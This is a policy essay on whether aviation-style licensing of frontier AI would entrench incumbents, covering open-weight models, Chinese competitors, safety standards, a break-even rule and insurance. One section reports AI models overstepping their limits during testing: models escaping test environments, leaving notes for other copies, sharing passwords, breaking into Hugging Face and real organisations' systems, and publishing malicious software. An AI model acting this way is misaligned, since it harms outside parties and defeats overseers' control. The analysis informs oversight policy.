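Staffing is likely to limit how many models a public centre can assess. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 people. If they did nothing else and had 36 models to assess in a year, each model would get one person-year of work. A queue at a public centre would hurt small labs more than paying for private tests would hurt the incumbent, so the centre would need either enough staff or a rule that let a model go on sale if the centre did not assess it in time.

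A draft US bill from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, and set up a national AI research resource. Bullock thought the main benefit would be building federal expertise before it was urgently needed. The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced soon afterwards, contains neither provision. California's SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

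Public money would help small labs more if it paid for tests rather than training. On the earlier assumptions, $100 million would not cover one training run at the American compute threshold, but it would cover the screening of 100 small models and full evaluations of 19. A subsidy for computing power would have to be many times larger to change who can reach the frontier, and some of it would go to labs that would never get there. Free tests would remove much of the cost that a licence adds, but a new lab would still have to pay for its own security and wait for a licence.

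## Open-weight developers: who would hold the licence after release

A regulator can test an open-weight model before release in the same way as a closed one. After release, however, the developer cannot correct or recall other people's copies, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards. In aviation, the holder of a type certificate keeps certain duties for as long as the aircraft is in use. If an AI licence carried the same duties, someone other than the developer would have to take on some of them, or open-weight models could not qualify.

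### What a certificate holder must do after the sale

A type certificate covers one design, and every aircraft sold under it has to match that design. An open-weight developer can meet this requirement more easily than Boeing can, because it can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Users can then check that their copy is the approved model.

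Controlling changes is much harder. Boeing needs the FAA's approval to change the 737, and an airline needs approved engineering data for a major alteration to one it owns. An open-weight developer can submit its own new versions for approval, but it does not control the versions other people make. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 people had posted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. At the $50,000 assumed earlier for a quick screening test of a small model, screening them all would cost more than $5 billion.

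An aircraft manufacturer must also report listed failures, and it learns of many of them from airlines. Anthropic's framework would give an AI developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it or having good reason to believe it happened. An open-weight developer cannot see how people use their copies of its model, so it could obey this rule fully and still have little to report. Outside researchers would make up for some of this missing information, because they can examine an open model directly and publish the faults they find.

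The last duty is to help correct an unsafe aircraft. Aviation does not rely on the manufacturer's control of the product for this either, since Boeing did not own the 737 MAXs that the FAA grounded in 2019. The manufacturer designs the repair, and the airline must install it or stop flying the aircraft. This works because the authorities have a register of aircraft and their owners, and there were only about 390 MAXs in service. An open-weight developer could publish a corrected model just as Boeing supplies a repair, but nobody has a list of who holds the old one. A regulator could compile one for companies that run models on large servers, but not for people who keep private copies.

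Anthropic's framework has no separate provisions for open weights, and parts of it depend on the developer still controlling the model. Its reportable incidents include the theft of a model's weights and malicious, unauthorised changes to them, but these categories are of little use when anyone may download and change the weights. An open-weight developer also could not comply with an order to limit access to a model already in use.

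Open-weight developers would spend less on protecting a model's weights, since they need to do so only until they publish them. Removing that cost entirely would lower the earlier estimate for a year of approval from between $32 million and $200 million to between $22 million and $100 million. The real saving would be smaller, because the developer would still have to guard each model during training and review.

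### How aviation approves changes by outsiders

Aviation already has a licence for companies that alter someone else's product. A supplemental type certificate approves a major change to a certified aircraft, and its holder need not be the original manufacturer. Israel Aerospace Industries, for example, converts used Boeing 767s into freighters by cutting a large cargo door into the fuselage. The company must show that the altered aircraft still meets the standards and report defects in its conversion.

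Other companies can sell their own versions of a part under a parts manufacturer approval, after showing that the part is identical to the original or, through tests and calculations, that it meets the same standards. The American company HEICO has built a large business this way, usually charging less than the original manufacturer. But approval did not guarantee access to the market. In 2016 the airlines' trade association, IATA, complained to the European Commission about how the engine maker CFM treated competitors in repairs and spare parts. In a 2018 settlement, CFM agreed to license its repair manual to workshops even if they used other companies' parts.

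An AI version of the supplemental certificate would make each modifier responsible for its own changes. If a company adapted an approved open model for chemistry research, the original developer would be responsible for the base model and the company for the adapted one. This approach is fairer than holding the original developer responsible for work it never saw, and it suits companies that sell their modified models openly.

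It suits the rest of the 100,000 Qwen versions much less well. Many modifiers are hobbyists or small firms that could not pay for an approval, and someone planning a crime would not apply for one. A regulator could limit the duty to large modifications, as the EU does with its one-third compute rule, but a small amount of further training can make a model more dangerous.

### Developer, modifier, host or deployer

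The licence holder could also be the host, a company that runs the model on its servers for customers, or the deployer, a company that builds the model into its own product.

| Licence holder | What it controls after release | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own later versions | Copies and changes by others |
| Modifier | Its own changed version | Further changes by people who download it |
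| Host | Access and monitoring on its own servers | Copies that people run elsewhere |
| Deployer | One product or service | How the developer trained the model |

The host is the closest counterpart to an airline. Thinking Machines, an American open-weight developer, also runs a service on which customers can fine-tune models without downloading them. The company notes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the provider of such a service can monitor use, maintain safeguards and withdraw access. Hosts also handle a lot of traffic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). That was about twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

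Licensing a few dozen hosts would therefore cover much of the commercial use of open models. But specialist hosts such as Fireworks compete with Amazon and Microsoft, which could absorb the fixed cost of a licence more easily. The licence would also not cover people who run a model on their own machines, as someone who wanted to avoid monitoring would.

Deployers are easy to find but poorly placed to test a model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a congressional report, says that Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on an American provider's servers for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, the food delivery company, had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. In such cases, an American regulator can easily reach only the host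 and the deployer. If the regulator made Airbnb certify the model, Airbnb would have a strong reason to switch to a closed model that its developer had already certified.

The most workable arrangement seems to be for developers to test models before release and for hosts to monitor use on their servers, with separate approval only for large commercial modifications. Even then, nobody could recall a private copy. Approving an open model for release therefore matters more than approving an airliner or a closed model, and a cautious regulator would refuse more often.

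### Why open weights matter for competition

Open weights let a company build an AI product without training a frontier model or depending on a company that has trained one. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, is one of the companies that Congress found using Chinese open models. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding tools, so if Anysphere could use only their models, its main suppliers would also be its rivals.

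Publishing weights can also help a new developer win customers. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that organisations can adapt such a model to their own data and choose where to run it. The developer therefore does not have to own enough servers for every user.

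Open models also limit what closed developers can charge, because any company with servers can offer an open model. Suppose hosts charge $1.20 per million tokens for an open model, and a customer thinks a closed model is worth $2 more. The closed developer can charge that customer up to $3.20. If the open model disappeared and the best alternative was a competitor's equally good closed model at $6, the developer could charge almost $6.

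The limit holds even if the open model's own developer raises its prices, because customers can switch to another host of the same model. DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level in August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software, surveyed more than 1,400 developers and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, and the most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

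OpenRouter's data probably overstates the use of open models, since it attracts customers who like to switch models. Menlo Ventures estimates that 88% of companies' spending on models went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but spending understates the importance of cheap models. If open models did half the work at a tenth of the price, they would receive only 9% of the money.

How much an open model limits prices also depends on how good it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, up from 175 at release. Earlier releases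 do not show a steady trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025.

These gaps leave out models that closed developers have built but not released. They also vary by task. Mozilla reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, nearly matched the closed leaders at working in a computer terminal but was well behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. Open models therefore limit prices most for tasks they already do well, and least for the newest capabilities.

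A licence could widen the gap between open and closed models if it delayed open models more. A two-month review for open models alone would have raised K3.1 Pro's gap at release from 64 days to about 125. If closed models had also had to wait two months, the gap would have stayed at 64 days and every customer would have got new models later.

### An American licence when the best open models are Chinese

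If Congress made developers responsible for every copy of a frontier model after release, American open-weight developers could not accept that duty. They would have to stop publishing weights or publish only models below the compute threshold. Amazon could still offer Ergo as a closed service on its own cloud, so it would lose less than a small lab that relied on open weights to attract customers.

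If the law did not cover Chinese models, they would take over the open-weight business. Companies could still use K3.1 Pro, so the best open model would be no further behind closed models than before, and closed developers would still have to compete with it on price. The licence would hurt American open-weight developers but do little to help Anthropic or OpenAI raise prices. It would also do little for safety, because a criminal could download the Chinese model.

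A law that also kept Chinese models out of American businesses would affect competition far more. By Raschka's figures, the best open model legally available would then be 177 days behind instead of 93, even if American developers kept publishing. If they also stopped, companies could choose only between the latest closed models and old open ones. Salop and Scheffman's model predicts higher prices in that case, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

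American policy has moved part of the way towards such restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed standards for either. Mozilla says that by September Washington had debated and rejected a ban on open weights. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open models.

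In November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their report (2026) compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because someone can adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

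The committees also worried that American companies would come to depend on China. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American closed developers would face less competition even without an American licence. This matters for estimating a licence's effect, because the cheap Chinese models available in December 2026 may not have equally cheap successors.

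Congress could instead encourage more American competitors. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes a concern that companies might have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees recommended an American open-weight initiative, and a bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Strict duties after release would discourage the American models that this policy is meant to promote.

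Amodei opposes banning Chinese open models. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that keeping them from American businesses would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and said this had never been his goal.

Amodei supports stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If these measures worked, Chinese open models would fall further behind and Anthropic would face weaker competition from them. Amodei gives national security reasons for the measures, and he may well be right, but they could still affect competition more than the licence would.

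### When should a regulator refuse an open release?

The best-known argument against special restrictions on open models concerns marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that a regulator should consider how much danger an open model adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools, and how well existing defences would cope. They found that there was too little research at the time to show the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. A related policy brief led by Bommasani became central to the policy debate, according to ComplexDiscovery.

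The argument depended on what models could do in 2024, and later writers have treated its conclusion as provisional. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thought the benefits of open frontier models probably still outweighed their marginal risks but warned that this could change with the next generation. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cited this as evidence that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

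Thinking Machines applied a marginal-risk test to its model Inkling before publishing it. Four outside organisations examined the model, and the company also tested versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests, since it could not count on the safeguards to last. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model would make harmful abilities easier to use, because it did not treat this comparison as sufficient.

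A regulator that used only this test could approve a series of small increases that added up to a large one. If it let each new model add 5% to the existing risk, ten releases would raise that risk by 63%.

The test would also keep American open-weight developers behind the Chinese leaders, whom they already trail by about three months on Raschka's measure. An American developer that tried to release a dangerous model first would fail, but once a Chinese developer had published one, an equally capable American model would add little risk and could pass.

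The alternative is to bar open release above a fixed level of danger, whatever other developers have published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach between treating every model as safe to publish and treating none as safe. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly argues for stricter conditions as models become more capable, and suggests that in future some weights might go only to verified users. The case for a fixed limit is that a developer cannot recall published weights, whereas it can withdraw a closed model that a regulator wrongly approved, or later publish an open one that was wrongly blocked.

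Releasing a model in stages is one way to act on that difference. Thinking Machines favours starting with monitored access and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it. Customers could use the model in the meantime, but hosts could not compete to serve it until the weights were published. If a closed rival released a better model before then, that competition might come too late to matter.

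Many technology companies reject the idea that closed models are inherently safer. In July, Microsoft (2026) published an open letter arguing that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses, while reliance on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land, and 235 by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Some signatories had a commercial interest in open models, including Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies that run them, and DoorDash, which uses them.

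Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but doubted that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might help someone create a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted to settle such disputes by testing models before release. The tests would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not to less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

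The same tests would still affect open and closed developers differently. Under Anthropic's framework, the assessment takes active safeguards into account. Suppose an open model and a closed one contain the same dangerous information about viruses. The closed model could pass because its developer blocks harmful requests and monitors users, while the open one would fail because its safeguards might not last. The results would reflect a real difference in risk, but closed developers would still benefit.

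The room Amodei's plan leaves for open models therefore depends partly on whether developers can train capable models without the dangerous knowledge. He cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as promising. Thinking Machines describes early results in which removing dangerous material from the training data reduced harmful abilities and left unrelated ones intact, but warns that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the developer had removed. If these methods fail, a strict test would eventually exclude open models from the frontier.

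### Safe harbours and the European exemption

A safe harbour protects a company from a legal penalty if it meets set conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes one to increase the supply of American open models. The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

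Such a schedule would help product companies, which could plan around future releases without relying on Chinese developers. It would help rival labs less, because the leaders would decide what to publish within the terms of the deal, and a free model from OpenAI could take customers from a start-up selling its own. An antitrust exemption could also let the leaders coordinate on more than security unless Congress kept it narrow.

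Ball proposed a different safe harbour, in which developers could choose to seek certification from government-authorised private bodies. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. An open-weight developer would value this protection highly, because it cannot stop misuse after release. But it might find certification harder to get, because Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring how people use a model, which he acknowledged open-weight developers often cannot do. A certifier could instead ask for more testing before release.

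The EU AI Act gives developers of open-source general-purpose models a limited exemption. They do not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

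The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the exemption narrowly. A developer does not qualify if it charges for the model, or if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts companies above a certain size. The newer Chinese licences that require large users to negotiate separately would probably not meet these conditions.

The exemption also does not apply to models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, which include most models above its compute threshold. An open-weight developer at the frontier therefore has the same basic duties as a closed one. The exemption reduces paperwork for small developers but does not help an open-weight challenger compete with the leaders.

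The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models does adjust one duty, which is to protect a model's weights. Developers that sign the code must protect the weights only until they publish them, and need not protect them at all if a more capable model is already available to download.

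## Weighing the safety gains against the loss of competition

Shutting out a small lab or an open-weight developer may be justified if licensing prevents a large enough disaster. Supporters of aviation-style rules can point to how safe flying has become, but it became safer for many reasons at once, and nobody has measured how much certification contributed.

### Why flying became safer

Airlines worldwide had one death per 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977 and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra described in MIT News' *Study*. The risk has roughly halved every decade. IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Its five-year average is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier.

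Barnett attributes safer flying to a combination of new technology, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. These causes are hard to separate because each affects the others. When investigators find the cause of a crash, the FAA may turn their finding into a design standard, so certification makes later aircraft safer by applying what the investigation found. Engines became more reliable partly because regulators demanded it and partly because airlines lose money when an engine fails. Better air traffic control and pilot training reduced accidents in both old and new aircraft.

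Airbus's *Accident Rates* reports that the newest generation of jets has a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the generation before. Airbus attributes this to software that stops pilots from flying outside safe limits. Regulators had certified both generations, so certification alone cannot explain the difference, although it did require Airbus to show that the software worked. Airbus has an interest in the comparison because it made most of the newest jets. The airlines that bought them may also have been better run.

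In the United States, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. NHTSA (2016), the American road-safety regulator, credits this jointly to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary group of companies and officials, and to new aircraft, regulations and other activities. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that inspectors check whether an airline has considered the hazards the team identified, and may watch it more closely if it has not. This part of the system relies on shared data and supervision after an aircraft has entered service.

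Differences between countries also suggest that certification is only part of the explanation. In 2018–2022, the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so much of the gap probably comes from maintenance, training, airports and supervision.

Certification may still prevent dangerous designs from ever reaching an airline, and those designs would not appear in the accident figures. Researchers cannot measure this effect directly because no comparable group of airlines flies uncertified airliners. Certification can also miss a fatal flaw, as it did with the 737 MAX. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence for a whole system of testing, supervision, investigation and repair, but much weaker evidence for a check before sale alone.

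### What approval needs in order to work

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether approval regulation could work for frontier models. The paper defines approval regulation as compulsory testing and a regulator's veto over sales. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, also worked on the study of rushed drug approvals.

A regulator's veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than they do. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to behave well, since it will need the same regulator's approval again. Most of the cost of licensing comes from the required experiments rather than the decision itself.

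Drugs are well suited to pre-market approval. A molecule stays the same after approval, regulators know which company is responsible for it, and clinical trials are hard to hide. Doctors have also studied common dangers such as liver damage for decades, so a trial with enough patients can estimate how often they occur.

Frontier AI has some of these features. Few companies can train the largest models, and they need data centres big enough for a cloud provider or an official to notice. But a model's risks can change when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to other software, so it is unclear when it needs a new approval. Someone can also steal a model before its developer applies for a licence. Supervision would need many more people than regulators now have. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the European Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 people.

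Carpenter and Ezell thought the most important obstacle was probably the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers can look for the dangers they have imagined, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate a probability from. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better during a test than in use.

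A licence improves safety only if its tests predict harm. In a hypothetical example, developers submit 1,000 models, 20 of which would cause serious harm. A good test catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly fails 49 of the 980 safe ones. A poor test keeps just as many safe models off the market but catches only four dangerous ones. The other 16 would go on sale with official approval, and customers might take fewer precautions with them. Wrong refusals, like long delays, would hurt small developers most.

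Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The 1906 drug law let federal officials inspect products and remove them from sale, but not veto new drugs. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs were effective until 1962, after testing methods had improved. AI regulators could similarly begin with reporting and add a veto later. The main objection to this gradual approach, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the world may not recover from the worst disasters.

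### The break-ins during testing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the damage. The trouble began during training, when one copy of a model left a note for others on a shared server on 12 May. Two weeks later, a copy reached the internet without permission. Copies working on separate tasks later used such notes to share passwords and divide up work.

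The July intruders ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. A licence for releases would not have covered the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it. An inspector with access to the company's records might have helped more. An OpenAI team had noticed the notes in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant they were.

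OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that three models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but the testing environment was connected by mistake. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers before the host site removed it.

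Anthropic at first saw these cases mainly as an operational failure. In September, after finding a fourth case, it revised that judgement and concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

A release check might have passed these models with good reason. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, and the company found that the filters on another model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. The finished product could therefore have been safer than the version tested. But outside reviewers might have found the records of the break-ins sooner if they could have searched the test logs.

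Testing can itself cause harm, even when a government does it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. A licence that required more hacking tests would need secure places to run them. This would add another fixed cost, which could be especially hard for a small lab with little security experience to meet.

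Anthropic's later experiments show how hard it is to interpret a better score. When the company recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the experiment cannot show how they would behave in a real system.

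A check at release works best against dangers that come from public access, such as a model helping a customer make a biological weapon. It is especially valuable for open weights, which nobody can recall. Theft, escape during testing and misuse inside the company can all happen before release. Aviation has separate rules for its own early dangers. A prototype needs an experimental certificate to fly, and test flights must avoid crowded areas. The AI counterpart would be security rules for training and testing, backed by inspections.

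### When a safety standard backfires

The effect of a standard also depends on which companies have to meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which then agree how to share the revenue. The developer then pays for some safety work, and the specialist can add more before the product goes on sale.

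In the simplest version, revenue rises with the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. The developer's and specialist's profits are

U<sub>G</sub> = δrβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub>²

U<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)rβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)²

where β<sub>0</sub> is safety when the developer finishes, β<sub>1</sub> is safety at the time of sale, δ is the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> set the two companies' costs. The table shows the results if r, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally.

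| Minimum safety | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If the law requires a minimum of 0.40 from the specialist alone, the developer can stop paying for safety, because the specialist must still reach that minimum. Final safety falls to 0.40, and the specialist pays for all of it. The developer makes slightly more money than it would with no rule.

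Minimums for both companies have the opposite effect. Without them, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. They would earn more if both did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. The law makes that promise binding. In the example, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third.

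Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever the two companies share the revenue and have costs of this form, some pair of minimums slightly above the unregulated levels makes both better off. Companies therefore have a reason other than excluding rivals to ask for regulation. The result is also an argument against putting all the duties on companies such as Airbnb that build products on other companies' models.

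The model is of little use for judging entrenchment, however, because it has only one general-purpose developer and no rival can enter. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that the regulator can measure safety. A real standard could benefit the companies that meet it while excluding a start-up that cannot afford to comply.

### A break-even rule

A licence is worth having if the damage it prevents in an average year exceeds what it costs. In symbols, the condition is

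Δp × D > C

where Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of a disaster, D is the damage a disaster would do, and C is the yearly loss from weaker competition and administration. If the loss is $10 billion a year and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the probability must fall by more than one percentage point, for example from 3% to just under 2%. Over ten years, a fall from 3% to 2% would reduce the chance of at least one disaster from 26% to 18%.

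| Yearly loss | Needed fall if damage is $100 billion | If damage is $1 trillion | If damage is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $10 billion | 10 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| $50 billion | 50 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |

If a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, even a licence that removed all of that risk would save an average of only $5 billion a year, which would not justify losing $10 billion a year to weaker competition. An imperfect licence would be justified only if the risk were larger. Suppose half the risk comes from released models, tests catch 60% of that half, and a fifth of what they catch reaches the public anyway through foreign models. The licence would then prevent 24% of the risk, so the yearly chance of disaster would have to be above about 4.2% to justify the same loss.

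Administrative costs would probably be a small part of that loss. At the earlier estimate of $32 million to $200 million per developer, approval for six developers would cost $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion a year, so most of a $10 billion loss would have to come from weaker competition.

Higher prices overstate that loss, because much of the extra money customers pay goes to the developers. In a market worth $100 billion a year, a 10% price rise that reduced purchases by 10% would cost the remaining customers an extra $9 billion a year. That money would be a transfer to developers, although customers would have good reason to object. The loss to society would come from the purchases that no longer happen. It would be about $0.5 billion a year if prices had been close to costs, and more if developers had already been charging well above them.

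Slower progress could cost much more. If a set of models were worth $60 billion a year to its users and weaker competition delayed it by one month, the delay would cost them $5 billion. If rivals never recovered, the loss could grow each year.

The break-even rule helps show what someone must believe to support a licence, but it has limits. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to measure a one-point fall. The rule counts a certain loss of $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equally bad, though many people would pay extra to avoid the second. It puts a price on deaths and treats permanent damage as a cost that someone can eventually pay. It also ignores the smaller harms that testing would prevent, the protection that useful AI might provide against other dangers, and any effect of market concentration on the risk of catastrophe.

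### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Developers might take more care if there were fewer of them. If an accident turned the public against the whole industry, each of five equal-sized companies would bear about a fifth of the lost business, while each of two would bear half and so have more reason to prevent the accident. With fewer companies, inspectors could also watch each one more closely. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that approval regulation may partly depend on an industry having few firms.

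But the prospect of concentration can also encourage a race. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies expecting the winner to take most of the market have a reason to test too little and release quickly. Many of the contributors worked for Martian, a company that directs customers' requests to different models and so gains from a varied market. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. A licence that protected the leaders might slow the race between them, or it might make other companies rush to join them before the rules took effect.

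The tradeoff also depends on the type of danger. If each developer independently has a 1% chance a year of releasing a model that lets someone start a pandemic, the yearly risk is 1% with one developer and 4.9% with five. Because one bad release is enough, every additional developer adds risk unless competition makes each of them more careful.

Having several developers limits the damage from a fault that affects only its developer's own customers. If every hospital used the same model, one fault could disrupt all of them at once. If five independent developers each supplied a fifth of the hospitals, a fault in one model would leave four-fifths working. The average number of hospitals affected per year would be the same, but a simultaneous failure everywhere would be extremely unlikely.

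Real developers are not fully independent of one another, since they often use the same methods, chips and suppliers. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside company. If a licensing system relied on two or three approved evaluators, one evaluator's mistake could similarly spread across the industry, however many developers there were.

Concentration can also weaken the regulator. If only two companies supply the models that banks and hospitals rely on, an official who suspends one causes widespread disruption and leaves its rival with a temporary monopoly. Knowing this, either company could resist demands that a smaller firm would have to accept. Quirke and colleagues also object that so much power in a few companies conflicts with democratic principles, an objection that would apply even if the companies' products were perfectly safe.

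### Liability, insurance and audits

Liability law excludes fewer companies than licensing, because a developer can sell its product without prior approval and pays compensation only if it causes harm. Lawsuits seem to have made some medical devices safer after the FDA relaxed its rules, but they work less well for catastrophes. A developer with $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance a year of causing $1 trillion in damage imposes an expected cost of $10 billion a year on society. Because it can lose only its assets, its own expected cost is $10 million a year. Liability therefore puts the least pressure on companies with few assets, including small ones with dangerous models.

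Compulsory insurance could fill part of this gap. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can inspect developers, charge riskier ones more and refuse to cover them. But a developer that no longer pays for its own accidents has less reason to prevent them (moral hazard). Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurer, but it did not fund the research.

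Trout found that insurance is most promising for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent such harm. However, ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophic risks. He therefore proposes a narrow mandate covering a few major developers, preferably through a single specialised insurer owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement merely by setting up its own insurer.

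Premiums based on risk would be fairer to small developers than a fixed approval cost, because a lab with a less dangerous model would pay less. But if the law requires insurance, an insurer that can refuse coverage has much the same power as a licensing agency. Under Trout's preferred design, the established developers would own the only insurer a new competitor could use. A legislature would need to guarantee fair terms for newcomers. It would also need to decide who pays for damage above the policy limit, since no private insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss.

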